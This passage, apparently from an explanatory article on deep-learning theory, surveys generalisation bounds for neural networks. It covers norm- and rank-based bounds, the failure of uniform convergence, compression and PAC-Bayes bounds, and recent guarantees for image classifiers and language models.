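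However, the theorem gives no useful bound for this network. With 60,000 images and $\delta = 1\%$, the square root is below 1 only if $d$ is at most 101. A single sigmoid unit with large incoming weights approximates a threshold unit and shatters 784 points, so $d$ is at least 784 unless we also limit the hidden weights. Bartlett suggested the result as a plausible explanation of why large networks generalise, and used it to support weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small.

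### Products of norms in deep networks

Bartlett's result also covers deeper networks. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most $A$, and the inputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the fat-shattering dimension of a network with $L$ layers is at most of order $B^2(cA)^{L(L+1)}\ln n/\gamma^{2L}$ for some constant $c$, again up to logarithms. For $A = 2$, the factor $A^{L(L+1)}$ is 64 with two layers and about $10^{33}$ with ten.

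Later bounds depend less steeply on depth. They measure the weight matrix $M_i$ of each layer by its *singular values*, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The largest is the *spectral norm*, the number of non-zero ones is the *rank*, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the *Frobenius norm*, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give one standard form, in which the gap is at most of order

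$$\frac{B}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\prod_i \|M_i\|_F^2}{m}},$$

where $B$ is now the greatest length of an input vector. Suppose that the images in the running example have length at most 10. Then a gap of 10% from 60,000 images requires $\|M_1\|_F\|M_2\|_F$ to be at most about $1.7\gamma$, leaving out the constant factor. A hundred hidden units with weight vectors of length 1 already make $\|M_1\|_F = 10$. Extra units with tiny weights would cost nothing.

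The formula has no explicit power of the width, but its product of squared Frobenius norms can still grow as one. If every layer has rank $r$ and all its non-zero singular values are 1, each squared Frobenius norm is $r$, and the required number of examples grows as $r^L$. In 2017, two groups, one of them including Bartlett, found bounds that use a product of spectral norms instead, along with a sum of one term per layer. Each term is small if the layer's weights stay close to a reference, such as their starting values. The product doesn't increase the bound if every spectral norm is 1, but it is 1,024 if ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2.

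Ledent and colleagues' own bound measures each layer by the sum of the $p$-th powers of its singular values. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm at $p = 2$ and approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0. After training, one can choose the $p$ for each layer that gives the smallest bound. At $p = 0$ the product of norms appears only inside logarithms, and a network with $L$ layers of width $w$ and rank $r$ needs on the order of $L^2wr$ examples. If the matrices have full rank, then $r = w$ and the requirement is on the order of $L^2w^2$, or $WL$, the same as from parameter counting. If the layers have width 1,000 and rank 10, the requirement is a hundred times smaller.

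One reason to expect low rank in deep networks comes from networks without activation functions. In these, penalising the squared weights of $L$ layers is equivalent to penalising the sum of the $(2/L)$-th powers of the singular values of the layers' product. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to this sum with two layers but 0.91 with a hundred, nearly as much as a singular value of 1, so the penalty favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

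### Bounds that get worse with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based guarantees can get worse as the training set grows, when they should improve. They trained five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on $m$ MNIST examples, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the 2017 bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to 30% of its original value while the bounds rose more than sixfold. The bounds' dependence on $m$ improved with larger training batches.

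They traced the problem to *uniform convergence*, which VC bounds and norm bounds both rely on. It requires training error to be close to test error for every classifier in a class at once. Their counterexample holds even when the class contains only the classifiers that training actually produces.

In the example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and $D$ coordinates of Gaussian noise with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example. Its weights on the noise coordinates become the sum of the $m$ training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. For a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the classifier's output in the direction of the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about 1 if $D = 1{,}000m$, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs.

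For a training input, the noise vector is part of the weights, so it contributes 32 and the output is $4 + 32 = 36$, on the correct side. If we reverse that input's noise but keep its signal and label, the output becomes $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier is wrong. The same happens for every training example. Yet the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

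A uniform guarantee may exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all classifiers. Some dataset and its reversal therefore both remain. The classifier trained on the first has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in the second. The guarantee must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100% between error on a dataset and test error, even when every classifier in the class has a tiny test error.

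Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell two concentric spheres apart in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the resulting dataset looked ordinary, but the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

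The result applies only to two-sided guarantees, which also rule out a training error far above the test error, and only to training without explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It is consistent with the theorem of Blumer and colleagues that distribution-free learning requires a finite VC dimension. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

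The first of two main replies, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), applies uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a related classifier that may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class with a small uniform gap. It then bounds the original classifier's error in terms of the surrogate's. In the linear example, a natural surrogate drops the weights on the noise coordinates. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered this classifier, and argued that a bound on it doesn't fully explain why the original works.

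In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Koehler, Zhou and colleagues require the guarantee to hold only for predictors that fit the sample exactly. This excludes the troublesome pair, because the classifier trained on one dataset doesn't fit the reversed one. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they prove that such a norm-based bound can explain why the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels and still predict well. Nobody has a comparable result for deep networks.

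### Networks that compress to few bits

Suppose that, before seeing any data, we fix a code that assigns strings of bits to networks, with no string forming the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of $2^{-c}$ over all the strings, where $c$ is a string's length, is at most 1. We can therefore give a network with a $c$-bit string a share $2^{-c}$ of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, for all networks in the code at once,

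$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{c\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a network fits all $m$ training examples and takes $c$ bits to describe in a prefix-free code fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its test error is at most $(c\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. Storing $W$ weights at $b$ bits each gives every network the same description length, $c = Wb$. If the code instead gives some networks shorter strings than others, the bound depends on which network training finds.

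The earlier limit of 8,650 bits, for 10% test error from 60,000 images, now applies only to the string describing the network that training found. In the running example, the limit is 0.11 bits per parameter. The ability to fit random labels no longer rules out a guarantee. A network that fits 60,000 random yes/no labels has a test error of 50%, so by the same formula its string is almost certainly longer than 43,000 bits.

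*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a network with random noise in its weights. If the network tolerates the noise, its weights don't need to be specified precisely, and the complexity penalty depends only on how much the distribution of noisy weights differs from a reference distribution chosen in advance. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for a trained network with more parameters than examples, an error rate of at most about 16% on a two-class version of MNIST.

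Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed ImageNet networks by pruning them and rounding the weights. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. They noted that a network with 90% training accuracy would have a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they achieved. The formula above gives an error bound of 36% for such a network, against a test error of 30%.

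Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compress networks during training. They write the weights as fixed starting values plus a random matrix times a short list of adjustable numbers, train only that list, and round its entries to a few learned values. A random seed reproduces the matrix, so the compressed description has to contain little more than the list. Their upper bounds on test error are 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. Destroying the images' structure by shuffling their pixels makes the networks harder to compress and the bounds worse.

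Using part of the training data to choose the code lowers the bounds to 1.4%, 16.6% and 40.9%. But Lotfi and colleagues found that training a network on that part and testing it on the rest gives guarantees that are about as good, so in this case the compression explains nothing further.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, also doubt that the tighter compression bounds explain why networks generalise. They found that the compressed network's training error is large and makes up much of the bound, while the complexity term hardly changes with the number of examples, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that the bound mostly measures how much accuracy the network loses when compressed.

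### Current guarantees for image classifiers

The smallest guarantees for image networks now come from methods that don't measure the weights at all.

| Source | Data and network | Test error | Guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | – | 58.2% | Compressed network |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Original network, through a surrogate |
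| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Original network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Original network |
| Than and Phan | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 57.9% | Original network |
| Than and Phan | ImageNet, Swin Transformer B | 16.4% | 43.1% | Original network |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet, DINOv2 features | 20.9% | 23.1% | Nearest-neighbour classifier on the features |

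*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error of unmodified networks by dividing the data into regions fixed in advance. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a separately trained surrogate and adds the rate at which the surrogate disagrees with the original network.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train five extra networks, each on four-fifths of the data. For each network, they classify the held-out fifth by a vote among the training examples that are nearest in its last hidden layer. They then bound the error of the full network, trained on all the data, by adding three rates, each with an allowance for chance: how often the vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the full network on fresh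 unlabelled images. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%.

Counting the extra network's own mistakes on the held-out fifth would replace the first two terms and normally give a smaller bound. The nearest-neighbour step is more useful as a diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18, the errors of the vote fell steadily, and the double-descent peak appeared only in the disagreement between the vote and the network's output layer. Parameter count is a poor guide to the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had a guarantee of 20.1%, while one with random weights and the same 11.7 million parameters had a guarantee of 65.8%.

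### Current guarantees for language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, rounded the weights of the Pythia models, an open family of language models, to 4 bits. With $V$ possible tokens and $C$ roughly the code length per training token (in natural-log units, or *nats*), their bound on the loss exceeds the training loss by about

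$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{(loss from rounding)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their illustration, a model with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter has a gap of at most about 1.8 nats. Its training loss is around 2 nats, and a guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11. So the model typically gives the right token a probability of 13%, and the guarantee is 2%. That is far better than guessing but much worse than the model's actual performance. It also covers only new tokens drawn after contexts from the training data, like the earlier bound that treats tokens as data points.

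*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtains much shorter codes by recording how a model was trained instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a shared random seed. A teacher, which learns from real data, picks one so that the choice follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The code contains only the list of picks, which is short when student and teacher nearly agree. Anyone with the seed and the list can rebuild the student.

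This takes about 1 bit per parameter for models with 20 training tokens per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, shortening the code from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the gap in the formula from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones have shorter codes, the opposite of what their parameter counts would lead one to expect. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best guarantee came after about one pass, because the code kept growing as the model memorised more. All these guarantees apply to the distilled student, not to its teacher.

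### Which measure to compute

| Situation | What to compute | How loose it has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data to spare | Error on held-out data | A measured 4.3% on 10,000 images guarantees 5.0% with 99% confidence |
| No labelled data to spare, but time to retrain | Held-out error of networks trained on part of the data, plus their disagreement with the full network | About three times the test error on CIFAR-10, with the nearest-neighbour step |
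| Asking how much structure a network found | Description length | 58% on CIFAR-10; 0.7 to 2 nats above the training loss for language models |
| Weight matrices of low rank | Rank-based bound | Far fewer examples than parameter counting requires, but still many |
| Comparing training runs | Held-out error, not raw weight norms | Norms can change by a factor of a million while the test error barely moves |

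The last row comes from a ResNet-50 that Zhang and Louis trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They computed its *path norm*, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. With a small training set, the path norm was about $10^5$ under one optimiser and 0.1 under another with the same learning rate. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised it above $10^5$. Measures based on the parameter count were stable but can't distinguish networks with the same architecture.

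Zhang and Louis propose testing a norm-based explanation of generalisation by varying the optimiser and learning rate, checking whether the norm ranks easy and hard datasets correctly, and checking whether it keeps drifting after the training error reaches zero. They found that one PAC-Bayes bound tracked the difficulty of the data well. The bound uses the probability that random weights fit the training labels, estimated with a Gaussian process, so it can't reflect the choice of optimiser or any other effect of training beyond that of the architecture.
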